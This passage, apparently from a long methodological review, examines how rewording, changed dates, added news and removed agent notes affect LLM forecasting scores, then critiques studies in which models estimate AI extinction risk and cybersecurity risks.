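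In the best controlled comparison from spring 2026, Metaculus varied the reasoning level rather than the wording of the prompt. It ran eight pairs of bots, each pair with the same prompt and model, with one bot at a standard reasoning level and the other at a higher one. The bot at the higher level scored higher in all eight pairs (one-sided p = 0.004, although the pairs shared their questions). With GPT-5.1, the average score was 4.6 at the standard level and 11.3 at the higher one, a gap more than three times the difference between the optimized prompt and the template in the live test on GPT-4.1. An ablation of reasoning instructions on current models would therefore have to test both levels, because instructions that help a model at the standard level may be useless or harmful at the higher one.

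## What happens when the wording, context or record of evidence changes

Paraphrasing a prompt should not change the forecast, though new instructions reasonably may. In experiments, paraphrases often do change individual forecasts but barely change average accuracy. Changing the evidence in the prompt, or an agent's notes on that evidence, can affect accuracy much more.

### Rewording the question

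Some of the clearest figures come from *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two forecasting tasks in the Chinese, US and Hong Kong financial markets. In the first, the model gives the probability that a price will rise after an event such as an earnings report. In the second, it predicts a figure a company hasn't published yet, such as next quarter's revenue. Both models worked inside two research programs, FinanceHarness and GPT-Researcher, which gather evidence before forecasting. All the outcomes came after the models' training data ended.

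The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning and counted how many predictions changed materially. An event forecast counted as changed if the predicted direction flipped, and a forecast of a company figure counted as changed if it moved by more than a set tolerance. They also made small numerical edits, such as changing the units or the number of decimals.

| Model and program | Event directions flipped by rewording | Company figures changed by rewording | Average of the two | Changed by numerical edits | Mean score change |
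|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, FinanceHarness | 19.3% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 8.7% | −0.0020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-Researcher | 20.7% | 26.7% | 23.7% | 9.2% | −0.0025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FinanceHarness | 14.0% | 19.7% | 16.8% | 7.0% | −0.0015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-Researcher | 14.0% | 23.7% | 18.8% | 7.8% | −0.0020 |

Rewording changed between 16.83% and 23.67% of the predictions, while the mean score moved by less than 0.0026 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

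Some of those changes would have happened without rewording. The comparisons are between answers to the reworded prompts and the original answers, and the original prompts were not rerun to measure how often their answers vary. The change rates for the numerical edits can serve as a rough substitute, because they also include run-to-run noise. If the two comparisons used similar tolerances, noise explains at most 7 to 9 percentage points of the change rate for reworded prompts, and rewording explains the rest. Rewording may have had part of its effect by changing what the programs searched for.

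The score change can also understate the effects of rewording and of the numerical edits, because it averages the two with their signs. A loss of 0.010 from one and a gain of 0.006 from the other would appear as a loss of 0.002. Across the 24 combinations of model, program, task and market, no change is larger than 0.0074, but 20 are negative, a weak sign that the original wording had a tiny advantage.

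A model that guessed at random would also keep the same average score however the question was worded, so the stable scores that Liu and colleagues take as evidence do not by themselves show that the models understand the tasks.

The event scores are suspiciously high. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.58 on live US events, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.105 under the paper's formula. That is close to the superforecasters' 0.096 on ForecastBench, even though predicting which way a price will move is notoriously hard.

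The change rates matter to anyone who acts on a single forecast. About one in six event forecasts moved to the other side of 50% after a rewording. Some of these changes may be trivial, because a move from 51% to 49% counts the same as a move from 80% to 20%. One practical remedy is to ask the question in several wordings. If the probabilities fall on both sides of 50%, the model does not consistently predict either outcome.

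When comparing systems by average score, researchers can mostly ignore the wording, at least for these tasks. But the study doesn't support ignoring it when using the average forecast, which can shift while the score barely changes.

### Variants of a benchmark prompt

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on Prophet Arena, the team's benchmark of questions from prediction markets. Every model gets the same news sources and current market prices. On a subset of 100 events, the team compared the default prompt with a more concise version, a more verbose one and a rewrite by Grok 4, all with the same formatting instructions. They also averaged the forecasts from the four prompts into an ensemble. The table shows the Brier scores, and the last column gives an estimate of how far apart the forecasts from two of the prompts typically were.

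| Model | Default | Concise | Verbose | Rewrite | Ensemble | Typical difference between two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.170 | 6 points |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 10 points |

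Yang and colleagues conclude that all the models are robust to these variations and that this justifies their default prompt. The scores are close. The default was the worst of the four prompts for three of the five models, so there is no sign that the researchers chose it to make the results look better.

Their standard for robustness is loose, though. They point out that each model's scores vary by less than one standard deviation, or about 0.01, but second and fifteenth place on the benchmark's full leaderboard are only 0.01 apart. GPT-5 came first with all four prompts, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.001 with the default prompt and 0.010 with the concise one.

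The ensemble scores make it possible to estimate how much the individual forecasts moved. For several forecasts of the same event,

average squared error = squared error of the average forecast + average squared distance from the average forecast.

Grok 4's four scores average 0.180, and its ensemble scored 0.177. The difference of 0.003 is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean, so a forecast was typically √0.003, or 5.5 percentage points, from the mean. With four forecasts, the average squared difference between two of them is 8/3 times as large, or 0.008, so two forecasts typically differed by about 9 points.

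Rounding in the published scores could change these estimates by two or three points. The estimates also include run-to-run noise, so the shifts due to wording alone are probably smaller than the table's estimates. The market prices in the prompt may also have limited the shifts by giving every model the same starting number. Yang and colleagues attribute the ensemble's lack of substantial improvement to the similarity of the forecasts, but even forecasts that differ by 9 points can give an ensemble an advantage of only 0.003.

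Changing the task in the prompt mattered far more than changing its wording. In one test, the models answered only Yes or No, ten times per question, and the share of Yes answers became the forecast. Brier scores rose by 0.052 to 0.074, to between 0.231 and 0.267. Yang and colleagues blame the coarse scale, since ten answers allow only steps of 10 percentage points. But rounding a forecast to the nearest 10 points adds less than 0.001 to the expected score, and even random variation in ten votes would add at most 0.025. A likelier explanation is that a model that gives an event a 70% chance answers Yes nearly every time, since Yes is the more likely outcome, and this makes the forecast far too confident.

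Yang and colleagues also asked the models for the probability of No and averaged the implied probability of Yes with the original answer. This improved the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.008 for every model except Llama 4 Scout. They say this supports the view that models are overconfident about Yes, although averaging two answers also reduces noise.

A separate prompt that asked for structured reasoning changed the scores of 12 models, with effects from an improvement of 0.019 for Grok 4 to a decline of 0.014 for Llama 4 Scout. Yang and colleagues call all these differences insignificant.

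All three rewordings kept the news and the market prices, so they support the choice of the default prompt's wording but can't show whether the prompt should include that information.

### Simulated traders and central-bank press conferences

Wording can matter more when a study measures the spread of a model's answers. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash read transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and simulate 30 traders forecasting interest rates. The standard deviation of the 30 forecasts measures how much the traders disagree. For two-year rates, it correlated at about 0.5 with how much the market moved.

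A revision from May 2026 adds a test with 15 versions of the prompt. Ten make minor changes, such as replacing "trading decision" with "investment choice" or listing the levels of risk aversion in reverse. The other five describe the traders or the market in substantially different language. Collodel ran each version once on 30 conferences and calculated

reliability = variance between conferences/(variance between conferences + variance between versions).

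A reliability of 1 would mean that all the versions gave the same result for each conference. The figures were 0.655 for three-month rates, 0.595 for two-year rates and 0.548 for ten-year rates, so 35% to 45% of the variance in a single measurement came from wording and run-to-run noise. Collodel correctly calls the figures conservative lower bounds, because one run per version can't separate the effect of wording from noise. For the same reason, the test can't show that wording has little effect.

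If the errors are independent, averaging five versions of the prompt would raise the reliability for ten-year rates from 0.55 to about 0.86. The main analysis instead averages five runs of the same prompt, which uses as much compute but doesn't reduce errors caused by the wording.

Changes in content had larger effects here too. Another model rewrote the prompt several times to bring the simulated disagreement closer to the market's. On later conferences not used for the rewriting, the correlation was 0.47 for the original prompt and 0.57, 0.37, 0.48 and 0.35 for its four successors. The best version (0.57) told the traders to disagree more when the transcript was ambiguous. The next version (0.37) set numerical targets for the disagreement and did worse than the original.

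### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, wanted to know whether researchers can test models on past events by telling them to ignore everything that happened later. In *Fake Date Tests*, they constructed prompts in which changing the date should not change the forecast, though it usually should.

One of their prompts sets the date as May 15, 2005. It gives the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation at the time, and asks for the interest rate a year later. The model must not use any other knowledge of the world after May 15, 2002. A second prompt keeps the statistics and the 2002 limit but changes the date to February 15, 2030. A model that obeys the limit can use the same information in both cases, and none about what came next, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

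Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with separate forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They used three open models from 2025 (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) and ran each prompt 100 times, for a total of 144,000 forecasts.

No model passed for any of the three indicators, even after a correction for testing 80 dates (p < 0.0001). A clear difference on one date is enough for a model to fail, so the p-values don't measure how serious the problem is. But the distributions differed on many dates, most noticeably around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic in 2020.

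The models used the date to infer which way the economy was going. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. In May 2021, the figures were similar, at 0.4%, 4.2% and 0%. With the true date of 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts than with the fake date, because they mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession. With the true date of 2021, they forecast higher growth than with the fake date, because they treated the figures as part of the recovery from the pandemic.

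The models' explanations did not always reveal this. Kimi-K2 explicitly referred to events after the permitted period. DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued plausibly for a recession using only the statistics in the prompt, which would not have raised suspicion on its own. But it weighted the same statistics differently when the date was 2030.

In a second test, the models could use everything they had learned about the period up to the true date. This is closer to how economists usually run such experiments. It can also detect a subtler problem, since a model's training covers the circumstances of 2008 in detail but won't cover next year's as well. All three models failed this test too. One Qwen3 reply dated August 2008 referred to the collapse in oil prices that came later that year.

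A model could also fail because it treats dates differently for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the date as far as 2035 and setting the limit on knowledge close to the models' release. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed much less than they had between true and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, depended on the month, but large differences remained when the true and fake dates fell in the same month. Eliseev and Seleznev treat a failure as a serious warning of bias rather than proof, and add that passing would not prove a model unbiased.

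Liu and colleagues found signs of the same problem without changing any dates. In 25 of 27 comparisons on their financial tasks, models scored higher on events from before their training data ended than on later events.

Memorized outcomes can distort a prompt ablation too. If the training data may include the answers to the test questions, one variant can beat another just because a detail in its wording, perhaps a specific date or a distinctive name, helps the model retrieve them. That variant would look more accurate in the test but have no advantage on real forecasts, so researchers should run ablations on events that occurred after the training data ended.

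### Adding news

Adding news to the prompt should change the forecast, and ideally improve it. Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* on 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered each question twice, first with only its text and the date it was created, then with up to ten news snippets from before that date added. The table shows the percentage of correct Yes or No answers.

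| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

News made forecasts considerably more accurate in finance and considerably less accurate in entertainment. Average accuracy across the categories only fell from 64% to 62%, so reporting that figure alone would suggest that news hardly matters.

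The differences between categories are less certain than they look because each category has only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points. All four models also read the same snippets, so a few misleading articles could lower all their scores at once. The effect of news also varied by model. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall in any category, and it got five more of the 150 questions right with news than without. The drops came from the three older models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

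Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. They report that GPT-4.1, without news, was correct on 88% of the geopolitical questions and had a Brier score of 0.40. A forecast on the correct side of 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25, and any other forecast has a squared error of at most 1. With 88% accuracy, the Brier score therefore can't exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

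The cause is probably an ambiguity in the prompt, which asked for a Yes or No and a confidence between 0 and 1. One published example is a No with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like the probability of Yes. Another is a No with a "high" confidence of 0.85, which must be the probability of No. Scoring both as the probability of Yes would penalize the second answer even though it was right.

The paper describes three ways in which news led models astray:

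- **Recency bias.** One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6050 on June 13. Without news, a model answered No with a confidence of 0.34, reasoning that the index had little time to rise. After reading about record highs, it answered Yes with a confidence of 0.54, and was wrong.
- **Rumour overweighting.** Asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model correctly answered No without news. It switched to Yes after reading headlines that such an increase was likely. The question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline, and they were not.
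- **Definition drift.** Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model first assumed that MATS was an academic program with a yearly application cycle, which was correct. The snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it changed its mind about what the question meant and got the answer wrong.

These labels fit the examples, but the examples all come from cases where news turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the stock question, raising the probability from 34% to 54% because the index was close to a record is not obviously a mistake. Showing that models give recent news too much weight would require comparing the size of such shifts with the outcomes of many questions, including those where the news helped.

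Definition drift is the easiest of the three to prevent. The prompt contained no background or resolution criteria, so the model had to infer what MATS meant from the search results. One sentence of background would have defined it. The news harmed this forecast only because that background was missing, and tests that add or remove one part of the prompt at a time can miss such interactions.

The quality of the articles also matters. Yang and colleagues describe two nearly identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart. Adding sources helped on one and hurt on the other, which they attribute to questionable forecasting sites in one set of sources. The paper is inconsistent about which date was which. In the main description, the sources hurt on July 4 and helped on July 9, but the text accompanying the chart reverses the dates. One of the sources listed for July 9 is a price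 prediction for July 12 that reports a recent rise to $118,000, so some of the material may have appeared after the event. An ablation of news needs a check of the articles' contents and publication dates, because otherwise its result may depend more on leaks and bad sources than on news itself.

### Removing an agent's notes

Murphy's forecasting agent, discussed earlier for its run-to-run noise, searches in several steps and keeps a running record of its current belief and the evidence for it. Murphy removed this record to see how much it contributed.

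The results are in points on the Brier Index, which is

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster scores 100 for perfect forecasts, 50 for always answering 50%, and 0 for being certain and wrong every time. Having the record of evidence raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.00 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.99, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.42. For illustration, if each agent had a Brier score of 0.12 with the record, removing it would worsen Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score to 0.142 and Gemini 3 Flash's to 0.134, but improve GPT-5.4's to 0.117.

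Run-to-run noise gives a sense of which effects are large enough to take seriously. If two versions of the agent each ran once on 400 questions, the standard deviation of 0.094 given earlier would mean that the difference between their index scores had a standard error of about

100 × 0.094 × √2/√400 ≈ 0.7 points.

The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. GPT-5.4's loss of 0.42 is well within this noise, so it doesn't show that the record did harm. The gains for the two Gemini models are about 3 and 4.5 times the standard error. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also seems too large to be noise alone. Perhaps GPT-5.4 tracks the evidence well enough in its own reasoning, but we can't confirm that from the scores.

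Even a real gain might not mean better judgment. If the record only made the agent's forecasts less erratic, that alone could produce a gain of up to 1.3 index points for an agent with a Brier score of 0.12.

Murphy excluded a fourth model, Kimi K2.5, from the comparison. Without the record, it submitted an answer in only 6.2% of its runs on questions from prediction markets, and the scoring counted each failed run as a forecast of 50%. Suppose that the few answers it submitted were as good as usual, with a Brier score of 0.12. Its average would then be

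0.062 × 0.12 + 0.938 × 0.25 = 0.242.

It would fall from 65.4 to 50.8 on the index. The record would appear to add almost 15 points, even though the model's judgment had not changed.

The exclusion makes sense for testing whether the record improves forecasts. But anyone who wants to run this agent with Kimi K2.5 needs to know that it usually fails to answer without its notes.

Much lower failure rates can distort a comparison too. If removing the record made an agent with a Brier score of 0.12 fail on 5% of its runs, counting those runs as forecasts of 50% would lower its result by 0.9 index points, nearly half the effect for Gemini 3 Flash.

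The result also depends on what replaces a missing answer. If failed runs were assigned the current market price as their forecast instead of 50%, a broken agent could score very well. On Prophet Arena's leaderboard, copying the market price came third among 24 entries.

### What averaging can fix

Most of these studies used different models and questions, so their effects are hard to compare directly. *FinForesight* is a partial exception, because Liu and colleagues varied both the wording and the evidence on the same US tasks. They first let the models search freely, then restricted them to pages from before the forecast date, and finally added a filter that rejected any text containing later information. Going from free search to the strictest setting lowered scores by 0.06 to 0.22, while rewording and numerical edits together changed them by less than 0.004.

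The lower scores are probably a better measure of forecasting ability, because the higher ones had depended on leaked information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's event score fell from 0.823 to 0.601, close to its score of 0.593 on live events.

Changes in wording mostly act like noise, raising some forecasts and lowering others, so averaging the answers to several paraphrases removes much of their effect. Averaging doesn't fix bad evidence. If half the prompts contain an article that reveals the outcome, the leak still improves the average forecast, and a misleading article that appears in every paraphrase will mislead the model every time. Someone has to choose and check the evidence that goes into the prompt. Notes like Murphy's need a separate test on each model, including a count of the runs that never produce a forecast.

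## Estimates of AI risk, which cannot yet be scored

When two prompts give different forecasts, researchers can usually wait for the outcomes and see which prompt scores better. They can't do this for forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction. If it did, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and a question without a deadline can never resolve No.

Even with many similar questions, it would be hard to show which of two low forecasts is better, because small probabilities receive nearly the same Brier score. If the true chance of each event were 10%, a study would need about 1,100 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing that a forecast of 10% scores better than one of 5%.

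Without outcomes, researchers can still check whether an estimate is stable when they reword the prompt, and whether it is coherent with the model's other estimates. The probability of extinction within 100 years can't exceed the probability of extinction at any time. The probability of extinction from one cause can't exceed the probability from all causes, and an event and its negation have to add up to 100%. A model that breaks one of these rules must be wrong somewhere, but a model that obeys them all can still be badly wrong. In this invented example, two prompts give these estimates:

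| Event | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction at some point | 10% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction within 100 years | 6% | 0.6% |
| AI causes extinction through loss of control | 8% | 0.8% |
| AI never causes extinction | 90% | 99% |

Both sets of answers are perfectly coherent, and both might stay the same under every paraphrase. The answers themselves don't show which set is closer to the truth. Choosing the more stable prompt could be a mistake, because a prompt that leads the model to repeat a well-known estimate will produce very stable answers even if that estimate is wrong.

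### One prompt and 241 models

The largest collection of such estimates is in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline given.

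In the prompt, Kauk also asks for a 90% interval around the estimate, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The prompt describes four possible causes: malicious use, an AI race, failures within organizations, and "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI systems. The model has to reply in a fixed data format, with the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

On November 6, 2026, Kauk sent this prompt five times to each model at each of its reasoning settings and averaged the five answers. The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with the researchers' answers.

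| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 4.6 points | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 0% to 70% |

The comparison slightly overstates how much the models agree, because each model's figure is an average of five answers while each researcher answered once. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' spread.

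Kauk varied the model, the reasoning setting and the run, and randomized the order of the four causes in every call. Any effect of the order is therefore part of the run-to-run noise. The reasoning setting barely changed the estimate (p = 0.25), although maximum reasoning raised the top of the 90% interval by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning.

Every call used the same wording, language and answer format. Before the request for a number, the prompt always included the same descriptions of four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism and automated warfare. These descriptions could easily affect the estimates, perhaps by making a catastrophe seem more likely. Kauk added them to the survey question, so the models' prompt differed slightly from the researchers'. Removing them would be a simple ablation.

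Kauk ran but did not analyze a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt. Testing more versions would have been cheap. The main study cost about $35, so repeating it with ten wordings would have cost about $350.

Kauk lists the single English prompt, default sampling settings and single interface as limitations, and suggests varying the wording, language and context to test how stable the models' answers are. Kauk also warns that model outputs are not beliefs, and that the question and its published answers may have been in the training data. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

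Paraphrases can also help detect this problem. A model trained on text about the 2023 survey may answer the survey's question with something close to the published results. If its estimate changed a lot when the question was reworded, this would suggest that the original wording had prompted the model to recall those results. If the estimate stayed the same, the model could still be recalling them, because a paraphrase of a famous question can also prompt recall.

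### What the reliability figures measure

Kauk reports a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five. Reliability here is the share of variance in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between combinations of model and reasoning setting, rather than from run-to-run noise.

Neither figure measures how much the estimates depend on wording. If a paraphrase lowered every model's estimate by 4 points, the median would fall from 10% to 6%, but the reliability would stay the same because neither the noise nor the differences between models would change.

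An effect that differs between models is even harder to notice. With only one prompt, it looks like a lasting difference between models. The reliability of an average of *K* runs is therefore really

(*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × prompt))/(*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × prompt) + *σ*²(noise)/*K*).

The reported reliability includes the interaction between model and prompt in both its numerator and its denominator, so it is higher when the models differ more in how they react to this particular wording.

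If a third of the lasting differences between models came from such reactions, the models' five-run averages under two different wordings would have a correlation of only about 0.57, even though the reliability within each wording was 0.85. Comparisons between models could change too. Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Other wordings might show the same pattern, but one prompt can't establish that.

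### How the question changes people's answers

Surveys of people give good reason to worry about the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All the researchers also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. One of the five was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

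| Question | Share of researchers answering 10% or more |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad effects | 38% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet more researchers gave the second a probability of at least 10%. The difference of 4 percentage points is 1.7 standard errors, so it may be chance. But it had a large effect on the medians, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share answering 10% or more passed one half on the second question, so the median was 10%, compared with 5% on the first. Reporting only the medians would make the second risk look twice as large as the first.

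The average answer to the last question is 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first. The last question's average should be at least as high as the first's, because "extremely bad" on most readings covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and the last question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence gets built. Its average may be lower because the question requires dividing 100% among five outcomes.

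The survey found larger effects on predicted dates. All the researchers were asked about the same event, high-level machine intelligence becoming feasible. Half gave the number of years until its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave its probability after fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

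Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but they gave the same chance to full automation of all occupations only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the researchers answered several questions about particular jobs before the one about all occupations.

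The most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of existential risk. In a survey of college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the institute showed examples of very unlikely events to people from the same sample and asked them for the odds of extinction, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a similar drop, of nearly six orders of magnitude, for extinction caused by AI.

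The second version changed both the examples and the answer format, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The examples may have lowered people's answers, or percentages may have raised them, because 1% can feel like the smallest reasonable answer. It's also unclear which version produced better estimates, since there is no outcome to compare them with.

In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, called the size of the effect surprising. The employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had views on these risks already, and on superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but the survey of graduates did not test it.

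No published study seems to have repeated this comparison on language models. A factorial design with four prompts would be enough to separate the two changes that the survey of graduates combined. The prompts would ask for either a percentage or odds, with or without the examples. Kauk uses a third format, a decimal between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as needed. The examples might have little effect on models because their training data contains so many published percentages, or models might copy the scale of whatever numbers the prompt contains.

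### Why agreement among models is weak confirmation

The narrow range of the 241 estimates is weak evidence that 10% is about right. Agreement among many forecasters is informative if they reach the same number independently, but these models learned from much of the same text, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

Researchers can check whether different models' errors are correlated by using questions with known outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors (forecast minus outcome) was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably been in the training data. For people, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

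The figure of 0.77 makes the models' mistakes look more alike than they may be. Both errors on a question include the same outcome, which creates a correlation even between unrelated forecasts. Imagine two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions of which a third resolve Yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.222 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between the errors is

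0.222/(0.222 + 0.0625) = 0.78.

Real models don't pick probabilities at random, and their forecasts may well share more than this example suggests, but the correlation alone can't show how much. A fair comparison with people would need the same calculation for individual people on the same questions.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is too large an error to be due to chance across 568 outcomes unless many of the questions were closely related. Extinction is the Yes outcome in Kauk's question, so a similar bias would raise all the models' estimates together, and they would still agree. We don't know whether the bias carries over to such an unusual question, and the three models are now old. Asking for the probability that AI will never cause extinction would be an easy check.

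Even a modest correlation between models' errors greatly reduces the benefit of using many models. By the third section's formula for the effective number of cases, 241 models whose errors had a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent models. If the correlation were 0.3, the top of the range that Spiro cites for people, they would still be equivalent to only 3.3 independent models. Adding another hundred models would hardly change either number.

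Kauk similarly writes that the estimates are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the models' training. Estimates from newer models are closer together than those from older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5. Newer models might understand the risk better, or, as Kauk points out, they may share more training data or similar alignment methods.

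### Substitutes for accuracy in risk modeling

People who model AI risks routinely use estimates that cannot yet be scored. They break a risk such as a ransomware attack into steps and need a probability or quantity for each one. Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to play the role of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the results promising but lists calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to test the estimates.

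One test is whether an estimate moves in the right direction when the assumptions change. The chance of a successful attack should not fall when the attacker becomes more capable, or rise when the target's defenses improve. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's capability, the target's defenses, and the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical AI system could solve. They asked simulated experts how much such a system would help an attacker. The estimates rose with the system's capability and responded sensibly to changes in the attacker and the defenses.

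The researchers also measured the system's capability with two sets of hacking tasks. For real AI systems with known results on both sets, the two estimates of how much a system would help attackers were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The researchers conclude that the method is internally consistent. That is reasonable, but the agreement doesn't show that either estimate is accurate.

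Such tests are useful because forecasts can fail them. But small reversals between neighboring capability levels may only be noise, so a researcher needs to know how large the noise is before calling them incoherent.

The tests can also be too easy to pass. A model that raises its estimate from 10% to 20% as capability grows does as well as one that raises it from 40% to 80%. If the questions are all asked in one conversation, the model can pass by giving a higher number than in its previous answer. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents this.

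Similar tests would work for estimates of extinction risk. The estimate should not rise if the prompt adds that nobody will build AI more capable than today's, and it should fall if the prompt adds that researchers have found a reliable way to control advanced AI. Kauk's more expensive models gave higher estimates, but that comparison is not a test of this kind, because it changed the capability of the model making the estimate while the AI described in the question stayed the same.

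Removing evidence is another way to test whether estimates depend on the right things. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five simulated experts predict how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, where the answers are known. When the panels had the agents' names and the description of the tasks, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.92 on another. Without that information, it was −0.22 and −0.40. The panels saw the other agents' scores in both cases. Guessing near the average of those scores would explain the negative correlations, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest.

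The predictions clearly used the information, and those of the two strongest models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Trusting the same method on quantities without a known answer requires a further assumption. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on stand-in tasks with known answers and sensitivity to evidence as necessary conditions for a reliable method, but meeting both does not prove that a method is reliable.

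The last common substitute is agreement with human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found that models' probability estimates closely followed those of nine cybersecurity experts. The models often gave much lower figures than the experts for quantities, such as the number of attackers. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI.

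A model's agreement with experts is hard to interpret when the experts disagree with each other, because it depends on which experts are chosen for the comparison. Lorenz and Fritz had simulated panels estimate the chance that attackers with AI assistance could develop working malware, and compared the results with estimates from two human panels. The two human panels' average estimates for the same task typically differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of the first panel on average, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the second.

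A disagreement can also expose a badly worded prompt. In a study of ransomware, simulated experts estimated far smaller ransoms than the human panel did. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was only about victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made this condition explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability.

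This is one of the few direct demonstrations that wording can change a model's estimate of an AI risk. The models' written reasoning supports the explanation, so the correction was justified. But researchers who look for ambiguities only where models disagree with people will miss others, including any that produce agreement by accident. They should check every question in the same way.

Expert groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI differ more than twelvefold, so there is no single expert view for a model to match. Grace and colleagues cite median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Many of these estimates are probably also in models' training data, so a prompt that makes a model agree with one group may only be making it repeat what that group said.

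## When a default prompt is justified, and what it can represent

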